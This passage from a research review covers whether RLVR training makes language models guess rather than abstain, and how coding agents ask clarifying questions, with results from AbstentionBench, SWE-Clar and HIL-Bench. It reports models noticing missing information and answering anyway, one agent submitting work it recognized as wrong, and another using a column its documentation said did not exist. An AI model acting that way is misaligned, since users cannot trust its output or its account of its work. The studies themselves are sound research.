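All these models were trained on theory-of-mind questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests transfer more directly, because it studies reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to RLVR on subjects like mathematics and code. They generally did no better on theory of mind than comparable models without that training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did not outperform DeepSeek-V3. The multiple-choice format was part of the problem, since the reasoning models did much better on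 Hi-ToM when the researchers removed the answer options. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are now old, and newer models may do better.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining. Yue and colleagues ask this in the title of their 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Zhu and colleagues cite that paper among studies in which RLVR narrowed the range of solutions a model explores. They contrast these studies with work in which reinforcement learning generalized more broadly than imitation.

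The usual test, pass@k, gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A pretrained model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries. Training that only makes successful attempts more common should therefore raise the score a lot when k is 1 and much less when k is large.

Yin and colleagues' results on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this prediction fairly well. RLVR on mathematics nearly doubled the success rate with one attempt, from 7.7% to 14.3%. With 32 attempts, the rate rose from 33.3% to 38.9%. On the 2026 exam alone, the untrained model solved 11 of 30 problems within 32 attempts and the trained model solved 9, though a difference of two problems is too small to conclude much from. Training on chat prompts improved mathematics almost as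 much as training on mathematics problems did, which also suggests that the knowledge was already in the model.

Zhu and colleagues' results give another reason to think that training helps models use what they already know, although the researchers interpret them as new capabilities. To obtain their guarantees, they compressed what the model had learned in training into as few bits as possible. For mathematics, the result took up 7,726 bits, less space than a few hundred words of text. Across the four subjects, the compressed models kept 84–97% of the full versions' performance. It is hard to see how so small a change could contain much new mathematics, but it could well contain instructions for using what the model already knew.

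On the other side, Stojanovski and colleagues argue that RLVR can create entirely new abilities, citing a set of games on which their model went from 0% to 3.3% after training on other games. But they tested only 50 problems in three runs. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would have a 22% chance of failing all 150 attempts. A clearer case would be a problem that the original model fails in thousands of attempts and the trained model solves regularly.

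The dispute affects what we should expect RLVR to teach models about intent. If RLVR mostly draws out existing ability, a model can learn to meet only the unstated needs it already sometimes notices. For example, it may sometimes guard against charging customers twice because it has read complaints about double charges. A small amount of well-chosen training might then be enough. If RLVR can build new abilities, long practice on software projects might teach a model ways to investigate a user's situation that rarely appear in text. In either case, the reward has to depend on whether the model meets the need.

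A researcher could test this on the checkout task by having the pretrained model, with some help in using the tools, write the module several hundred times and counting how often it checks for an existing payment. If a few attempts include the check, the model already has the ability and training only has to make it common. Training would benefit the shop owner even then, because the owner gets one module rather than the best of several hundred.

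## Whether this training makes models guess when information is missing

RLVR should teach a model to guess if it sometimes rewards lucky guesses but never rewards pointing out that information is missing. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce made-up answers, reports the usual conclusion that standard RLVR makes models more confident and less likely to abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, when the information does not support one. If this is right, RLVR could make a coding agent worse at handling incomplete requests even as its code improves.

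### What AbstentionBench measured

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail. In one, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern very recent events, depend on opinion or have no known answer. The benchmark also includes mathematics and science problems from established tests, with everything before the final question deleted.

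Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each response as abstaining or not. Asking for clarification, pointing out what is missing, and answering for several possible readings all count as abstaining. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model could get perfect recall by abstaining on every question, but on most datasets the models rarely abstained on answerable ones.

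In the best-known result, fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from two pairs of models. Abstention recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. The average drop is therefore 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original rate.

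Neither pair tests RLVR directly, because the developers fine-tuned both reasoning models to imitate worked solutions, called reasoning traces, instead of training them by RLVR. R1 did learn by RLVR, so the Llama distilled from it may have copied a habit that RLVR produced. But if nearly every trace ends in a definite answer, imitation alone is enough to teach a model to always give one. OpenAI's o1, which did learn to reason through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 0.66, only slightly below GPT-4o's 0.69.

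### Tülu 3, stage by stage

The developers of Tülu 3 published a copy of the model after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure the effect of RLVR separately. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The last was RLVR on mathematics and instructions that a program can check.

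| Stage | Recall, 8B model | Recall, 70B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger. The researchers conclude that RLVR degrades abstention, but these drops are tiny compared with 24 points and could be noise, since there is only one released model per stage and the judge is wrong 12% of the time. Both models also abstained more after all three stages than before any of them. An exception was questions with missing context, which most resemble an incomplete request. Recall on these fell during training, but the sharp drop came in supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because that stage's data contained few such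 questions.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined the same 8B model and found that confident errors rose from 2.79% after DPO to 3.83% after RLVR. A model can make more confident errors without abstaining less, so this is only indirect support. Tülu 3 dates from 2024, and developers have relied on RLVR much more heavily since then, so a small effect there doesn't rule out a larger one in current models.

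### Newer measurements

The clearest newer experiment is in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models by reinforcement learning on complete problems, rewarding only correct final answers, then tested them on 274 problems that lacked a premise or had a faulty one. A response scored 0 if it silently made up the missing information, 50 if it abstained and 100 if it asked for what was missing. After training, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 3.3 to 6.2.

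The different starting points probably explain why Llama's score did not fall. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the Qwen models on their own synthetic data, which seems to have taught them something about incomplete problems. Llama had not been fine-tuned this way and started near the bottom of the scale, so its score had little room to fall.

The Qwen models may still be able to recognize when information is missing. On two other sets of unanswerable problems, the researchers added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. With that instruction, Qwen3-8B declined 72.6% of the problems in one set before the answer-only training and 74.1% after it. In the other set, the rate rose from 45.8% to 52.1%. The training apparently made the model worse at declining by default, but adding one sentence to the prompt could reverse much of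 that effect.

Other recent comparisons are less direct. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions of the same models. The prompt warned every model that information might be missing. The reasoning models were much better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. They attribute the difference to reasoning training, but that training usually combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may also come from better answers to answerable questions. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a small accompanying study.

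*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off. Without access to documents, it scored 45.0 for declining unanswerable questions with reasoning off and 6.7 with it on. But GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, scored 43.0 on the same questions, and GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, scored 0.0. Reasoning models evidently differ a great deal, so their developers' choices must matter.

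Tong and colleagues tested nine existing models on 274 problems. GPT-5 scored highest, at 20.1, but a model that abstained every time would score 50. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer flagship models may do better.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that information is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately. In one of its examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. The model is asked how many slices are left, but isn't told how many there were at the start.

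The problem doesn't say how many slices there were. If there were N, then Bill and Mark together received 7N/12, and the number left is

5N/12 − 2.

A 12-slice pizza would leave 3 slices, and a 24-slice pizza would leave 8. A model may write that the total is missing and that 12 is divisible by both 3 and 4, then assume 12 slices and answer "3".

To count such cases, one judging model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information, and another checked whether the final reply abstained. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the missing information in 45.3% of incomplete questions but abstained in only 18.6%. It mentioned the gap and answered anyway in 26.7% of cases, and did not mention the gap in 54.7%. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, these last two figures were 31.8% and 47.1%. Both models failed more often without mentioning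 the gap than after mentioning it, so training them to abstain whenever they mention a gap would prevent fewer than half of their failures.

Kirichenko and colleagues give an example from s1.1. The model has to choose among four answers for how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 meters above the ground. It writes that the problem doesn't give the ladder's length, and later that it doesn't give the speed of the base. It tries lengths of 5 and 6 meters, works backwards from the answer options and chooses 6√2 meters per second. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged it to guess, but the same thing happens with open questions.

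More reasoning does not necessarily stop models from guessing. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually mention the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, so they could still decide to answer in the rest of it.

### Rewarding models for abstaining

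The simplest fix is to include incomplete problems in the training and reward the model for abstaining on them. Gu and colleagues did this with a set of mostly mathematical problems, some complete and some with a premise removed. On an incomplete problem, abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. GPT-4o classifies each response into one of these categories.

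Suppose a model assigns probability u to a problem being incomplete, and it answers complete problems correctly 90% of the time. Answering then earns 0.9(1 − u) on average. With an ordinary verifiable reward, abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer even when u is close to 1. With the new reward, abstaining earns u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1 on average, so the model should abstain when u is above about 0.66.

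This training raised the distilled model's abstention rate on incomplete questions from 18.6% to 52.7%, and the Qwen model's from 21.1% to 63.6%. But prompting the untrained models to first check for missing information worked about as well, with rates of 52.7% and 65.8%.

The team's full method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write down whether the problem is answerable before it starts solving. If it judges the problem unanswerable, it must say so and stop. The model first imitates 1,091 examples of this format, then earns additional rewards for using it and for replying in line with its own judgment. Abstention rose to 88.5% in the distilled model and 72.4% in the Qwen model, and both abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap. The test questions included history, science and medicine, so the behavior was not limited to mathematics. The team trained each version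 only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Other researchers reward stopping promptly. Tsvilodub and colleagues add up to 0.5 for a correct result and subtract up to 0.5 for unnecessary reasoning:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here acc is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model identifies the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences in total, its reward is 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, its reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by identifying the gap later, but the researchers found that models mostly shortened the reasoning that followed.

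Researchers trained four small models on questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Recall on separate test questions rose by about 15 to 18 points, depending on which of the paper's two averages one uses, and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter. Recall also improved significantly when the researchers rewarded only the correct result, so most of the improvement may come from counting abstention as correct.

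### Rewarding models for asking

Abstaining doesn't get the user much closer to an answer. Tong and colleagues therefore gave different rewards to different ways of handling missing information. In the pizza problem, the bare answer "3 slices" would earn −1, and "Assuming 12 slices, 3 are left" would earn −0.3. "I can't tell from this information" would earn 0.3, and the formula 5N/12 − 2 would earn 0.6. The question "How many slices did the pizza have?" would earn the full reward of 1.

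The researchers generated 120,000 incomplete problems by removing or altering a condition needed for the solution, and such problems made up about 30% of the training mixture. Qwen3-8B then scored 51.7 on the 274 test problems, compared with 8.7 after answer-only training and 48.7 after training that simply rewarded "I don't know". The small lead over "I don't know" training is not very convincing, because the test used the same scale of preferred behaviors as the reward. But abstention did appear early in training, and formulas and questions gradually replaced some of it.

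In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an environment that answers the model's questions, unlike in the experiments above, where nobody did. They deleted a sentence containing a number from each of many math problems and mixed these with as many complete ones. If the model answers an incomplete problem, it receives negative feedback and can try again, up to four turns in total. If it replies that information is missing, the environment supplies the deleted sentence and the model can solve the problem.

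The reward for detecting missing information makes up 30% of the total and halves with each turn the model delays, while the other 70% depends on a correct final answer. Requesting information when a problem is complete incurs a penalty. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, went from detecting 4.6% of the gaps to 90.8%, and from solving 1.8% of the incomplete problems to 61.6%. Imitation training on the same data reached only 64.6% and 31.6%. The model also improved on questions that required combining facts or using common sense, from which the researchers had removed information in the same way.

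However, the model only had to write "insufficient information", and the environment then supplied the right sentence. The model never had to work out a good question, but a real user would need to know what was missing.

### Whether ordinary problem-solving suffered

A model could become more cautious at the cost of solving fewer ordinary problems. The cost was small in most of these experiments.

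| Training | Model and test | Comparison | Score before or without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining (Gu and colleagues) | R1-distilled 14B, complete questions | Untrained model | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| Judge-Then-Solve (Gu and colleagues) | R1-distilled 14B, complete questions | Untrained model | 91.8 | 86.8 |
| Reward for asking (Tong and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Answer-only training | 93.9 | 91.5 |
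| Reward for asking (Tong and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Answer-only training | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| Reward for asking early (Qiu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Untrained model | 52.0 | 69.7 |
| Reward for asking early (Qiu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Untrained model | 26.4 | 34.0 |

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. The reward for stopping promptly lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points, averaged over the four models. Judge-Then-Solve had the largest drop in the table, partly because the model declined to answer 7.6% of the complete questions. The gains in the last two rows may not come from learning to ask, because half of the training used ordinary problems with ordinary rewards.

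In a shorter experiment, Tong and colleagues raised the proportion of incomplete problems from 10% to 50%. The model's score on incomplete problems rose from 28.3 to 53.2, but its GSM8K score fell from 92.5 to 82.1.

### Deleted numbers and unstated needs

The problem seems to be what developers reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Tong and colleagues used the same algorithm throughout their experiments with Qwen models. The models became worse at handling missing information when the researchers rewarded only answers, and much better when they added incomplete problems and rewarded replies other than answers. Reinforcement learning may even teach abstention better than imitation does. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that extensive imitation training produced the most refusals of unanswerable questions but also the most refusals of answerable ones, while RLVR achieved a better balance.

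Most of this evidence comes from problems with a deleted or altered condition, which is relatively easy to notice. Anyone who tries to calculate how many slices of pizza remain soon finds that a number is missing. Tong and colleagues found that models have more trouble when a problem still looks complete. In one example, f(n) is the sum of the factors of n for every positive integer n below 10, and the question asks for f(f(11)). A model can easily calculate f(11) = 12 and f(12) = 28 without noticing that the definition covers neither number.

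The shop owner's request is harder still, because a programmer can write the whole retry module without any information the request leaves out. A model trained to judge answerability first could reasonably conclude that it has enough to start. AbstentionBench includes questions with false premises, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. A model can reject that premise from general knowledge, but it could learn only from the logs that the shop owner is wrong about timeouts.

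## When coding agents ask the user

An agent that lacks information can ask for it. To benefit from asking, it has to notice that the instruction is incomplete, ask a useful question, and build what the answer requires. A model can be good at one of these steps and bad at another, so a test that checks only whether the finished code works cannot show which step failed.

### Projects for paying clients

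*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files, and can question a simulated client that has the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, plays the client, and a supervising model checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent can ask any number of questions, but only before it starts coding.

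The researchers then start two runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent writes the software without further help, and the implementation score is the percentage of projects that pass every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers roughly five questions per project about what the client wants. A correct answer scores 1, an incomplete one 0.5 and a wrong one 0, and the average is the clarification score. The runs are kept separate so that the agent writing the code can't pick up hints from the questions.

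| Model | Implementation score (%) | Clarification score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55.0 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.0 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39.0 | 73.2 |

The two scores correlate at 0.89 across the nine models, so models that understand the client better also tend to deliver more working projects, though more capable models are probably better at both anyway. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the implementation scores overlap, at 58 to 76 for GPT-6 Astra and 50 to 69 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage.

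Another experiment gives better evidence that the conversation itself matters. The researchers gave two models the same projects under three conditions, with no client to ask, with the usual conversation, and with the complete requirements from the start. Luna's implementation score was 6% without a client, 49% with the conversation and 75% with complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. A quarter or more of the projects failed even with complete requirements, so some failures had causes other than missing information.

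Much of the remaining loss probably comes from questions the agents never asked. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. When the client fully explained a requirement, the models gave a wrong answer about it only 3–6% of the time.

Models sometimes explained a requirement correctly but wrote code that failed it. This happened for 6–8% of all requirements, depending on the model. In one project, Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted any input into a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so the program raised no error. One such mistake fails the whole project, because a project must meet every requirement to pass. GPT-6 Astra's code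 met 88.5% of the individual requirements, but only 67% of its projects passed.

*SWE-Clar* is a weaker test of whether agents notice gaps on their own. Its prompt instructs the agent to check whether the deliverable, inputs and outputs, and acceptance criteria are clear, and to ask the client about anything missing.

### Planted gaps and the cost of asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) leave more of the decision to the agent in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Human annotators planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task.

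In 42% of the blockers, necessary information is missing. For example, one database question is about the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in southern California.

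The annotators had to choose answers that nobody could guess or find in the project. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers.

The agent can send a question to a tool called "ask_human" at any time. A language model then compares the question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". According to the agent's prompt, a knowledgeable person is available, but it has to work out what to ask, and many blockers become visible only after some exploration. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

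To score the questions, the researchers use precision P, the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall R, the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Recall is 4/5 = 80% and precision is 4/50 = 8%, so

Ask-F1 = (2 × 0.08 × 0.80) / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 14.5%.

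An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which is too high a score for an agent that asked 50 questions. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

The table shows how the first four models did. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Model and task type | Solved with all information (%) | Solved when it has to ask (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
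|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
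| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The fall is large partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so it can find most of the missing information and still fail most tasks. If an agent had a 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others, it would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts. It would have a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39% on the database tasks, where its recall was 61%.

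Trinh and colleagues suggest that programming is harder because models have learned so much about common engineering practice. Models fill gaps in a request with sensible defaults, even when the project needs something else. A database question about "overcrowded" schools has no such default, so the gap is easier to recognize.

### Different ways of failing

Another language model classified more than 3,600 failed attempts, and the three model families turned out to fail in different ways.

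The GPT models rarely asked questions. They averaged 1.0 to 1.8 per task, although the average task has almost four blockers. More than half of these questions were relevant, but the models mostly acted on mistaken assumptions without treating them as uncertain. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" even though it had documentation stating that the column did not exist in the database.

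Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task. It resolved many blockers, but almost two thirds of its questions were irrelevant, often because they were too broad. It asked only 2.7 questions per programming task and resolved far fewer blockers.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as other models, and sometimes submitted an answer despite recognizing that it was stuck. The researchers report this for 45% of its "alignment" failures on database tasks, a category that includes pursuing the wrong goal and submitting work known to be wrong. That was 9 of 20 attempts when the model had nobody to ask, compared with 8 of 20 when it had the question tool. This resembles the failure that Gu and colleagues measured in reasoning models, but the sample here is very small.

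The researchers regard these patterns as stable properties of each model. The evidence for that is mixed, because the models' failures looked much more alike on programming tasks, where Claude's precision was less than half what it was on database tasks.

Newer models do far better. On the leaderboard that accompanies Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the highest score in December 2026 was 79.7, for Muse Wonder 1.0. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, GPT-6 Astra 65.3 and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved within three attempts when the agent has to decide what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24 in the paper, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, the top score is about twice Opus 4.6's leaderboard score. Some of the improvement may come from better coding, and 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so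 developers could have trained on them.

### Asking without being told to

Users will not always remind an agent that it can ask questions. An earlier study, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of such reminders. It used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail, and compared three conditions. In the Full condition, the agent received the original issue. In the Hidden condition, it received the short version and could not ask questions. In the Interaction condition, it received the short version and could question another copy of GPT-4o, which had the original.

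When the models could interact with the user, they solved up to 74% more issues than in the Hidden condition. Interaction brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% of the success rate it had with full information, but brought Llama 3.1 70B to only 54% of its own. However, the prompt in this experiment required the agent to ask questions, because the models almost never asked without that instruction.

In a second experiment, each agent received either the full or the shortened issue and had to decide whether to ask questions. When the prompt said it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened issues and asked unnecessarily about 8% of the full ones. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Under the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 94% of the shortened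 issues and 93% of the full ones, so whether it asked hardly depended on whether information was missing.

This should have been an easy test, because the shortened issues lacked the code snippets and error messages that programmers normally include. But the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that sensibly read the code first and asked after the third turn would have counted as not asking.

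The models in *Ambig-SWE* are now old. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 419 short programming problems from which annotators had deleted one to three pieces of information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, when about 1.65 were needed. With extended reasoning on, it solved slightly more of the complete problems (50.0% against 48.8%) but asked even fewer questions (0.24 per problem). When two pieces of information were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases.

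Both settings use the same trained model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison shows only that longer reasoning did not help it ask more questions. It doesn't measure what RLVR contributed to the model's behavior in either setting, so it can't show whether training a model to reason teaches it to ask.

Some of the questions that Fang and colleagues expected were also unnecessary. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The annotators deleted a sentence promising that the stack is never empty when a card has to be removed, but a careful reader can work this out from the remaining numbers. The model failed because its program started with an empty stack, although the text still mentioned the 100 cards. In another example, the annotators deleted the sample answer, but the problem still asked for the shortest palindrome, and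 the model produced a longer one. These are ordinary reading errors, and counting them as missed questions makes models look worse at asking than they are.

More recent agents still miss necessary questions when a prompt merely invites them to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models. With all four models, collecting many possible questions and then discarding the unnecessary ones worked better than direct prompting. Agents therefore seem to miss questions at least partly because they don't search thoroughly for gaps, and developers can improve that search without training a new model.

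### What makes a question useful

An agent that asks more questions does not necessarily learn more. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, yet they obtained about the same amount of new information. Claude usually explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would not know. It would be better to ask that person what the software should do, or what exactly happens when it fails.

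An agent can also ask a good question and then fail to use the answer. When the user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it searched the project for them anyway. Its success rate was 52% on issues where it had been told the locations and 55% on the others. The two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, so the answers probably did no harm, but they evidently did not help much.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, add the user's time to the assessment. They altered 750 programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". A fixed script supplies the user's replies. The researchers record the turn in which the agent obtains each missing condition, and a condition obtained in turn t earns

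1 / log₂(t + 1).

A condition therefore earns 1 if the agent obtains it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, and 0.5 in the third. Conditions it never obtains earn 0. Otherwise, an agent that obtained one easy condition immediately and then gave up would look very efficient.

GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each, and tended to put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took an average of 2.4 turns for each. It would ask about the type of data, wait for a reply, and only then ask about the sorting order.

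ClarEval rewards an agent for asking several things at once, but in HiL-Bench a single question can resolve at most one blocker, even if it mentions three. An agent trained to do well on one benchmark might learn a habit that lowers its score on the other. Which habit is better for a user depends on whether that user prefers one long message or several short ones.

Vague terms caused the most trouble in *ClarEval*. Like the shop owner's request, "clean up the list" does not look incomplete. When GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions, it solved 6.7% of the problems with a vague term, 9.8% of those missing a goal, and 10.4% of those missing a technical condition. It solved 89% once the ambiguities were resolved.

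### When to ask

A question can also come too late. To isolate the effect of timing, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, prevented agents from asking and instead gave them the missing information at a chosen moment. They measured how many actions a model needed when it had all the information from the start, then inserted a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The message supplied, for example, the goal (what the agent should produce) or the input (which data it should use).

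The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
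| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, while learning it late didn't help. The researchers conclude that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none. Their programming results contradict this, since even an answer 90% of the way through a task raised the success rate considerably, perhaps because an agent can often rewrite code it has already written. Each row rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of a model and a task, and the shortest programming tasks take a single action, so all five points at which the answer could arrive coincide. The programming results are therefore good evidence that a late answer can help, but poor evidence of how quickly its value declines.

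Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask the user questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Halfway through is late to ask about an unclear goal. But GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with Claude's 11%, so asking more often and slightly earlier was not enough to make it more successful.

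Li, Wang and colleagues compared letting agents ask questions only before coding with letting them ask throughout. When the agents could ask throughout, Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26%, and that of GLM-5.3 Flash from 39% to 13%. Both models also explained the requirements less accurately. The researchers suspect that new answers get mixed up with old assumptions and half-finished code. Another possibility is that an agent that can always ask later puts off its questions and then never asks them.

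Together, the results from *SWE-Clar* and HiL-Bench favor reading the project first, asking questions next and writing code last, at least for requirements that the client already knows. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the files before and between questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 found few blockers in HiL-Bench when it could not explore.

### Users who know all the answers

Unlike the shop owner, the simulated users in these studies have a correct account of what they want. In HiL-Bench, the user has a list with the answer to every blocker. In *Ambig-SWE*, the user has the original issue and replies "I don't have that information" to any question the issue does not cover. The agent has to recover information that an annotator or another model deliberately removed.

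*SWE-Clar* is closer to real clients because its requirements come from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers. Some of these clients may have thought of a need only after seeing early work or hearing a freelancer's suggestion. But if the researchers identified such a need, the simulated client knows it from the start, so the agent can learn it by asking directly.

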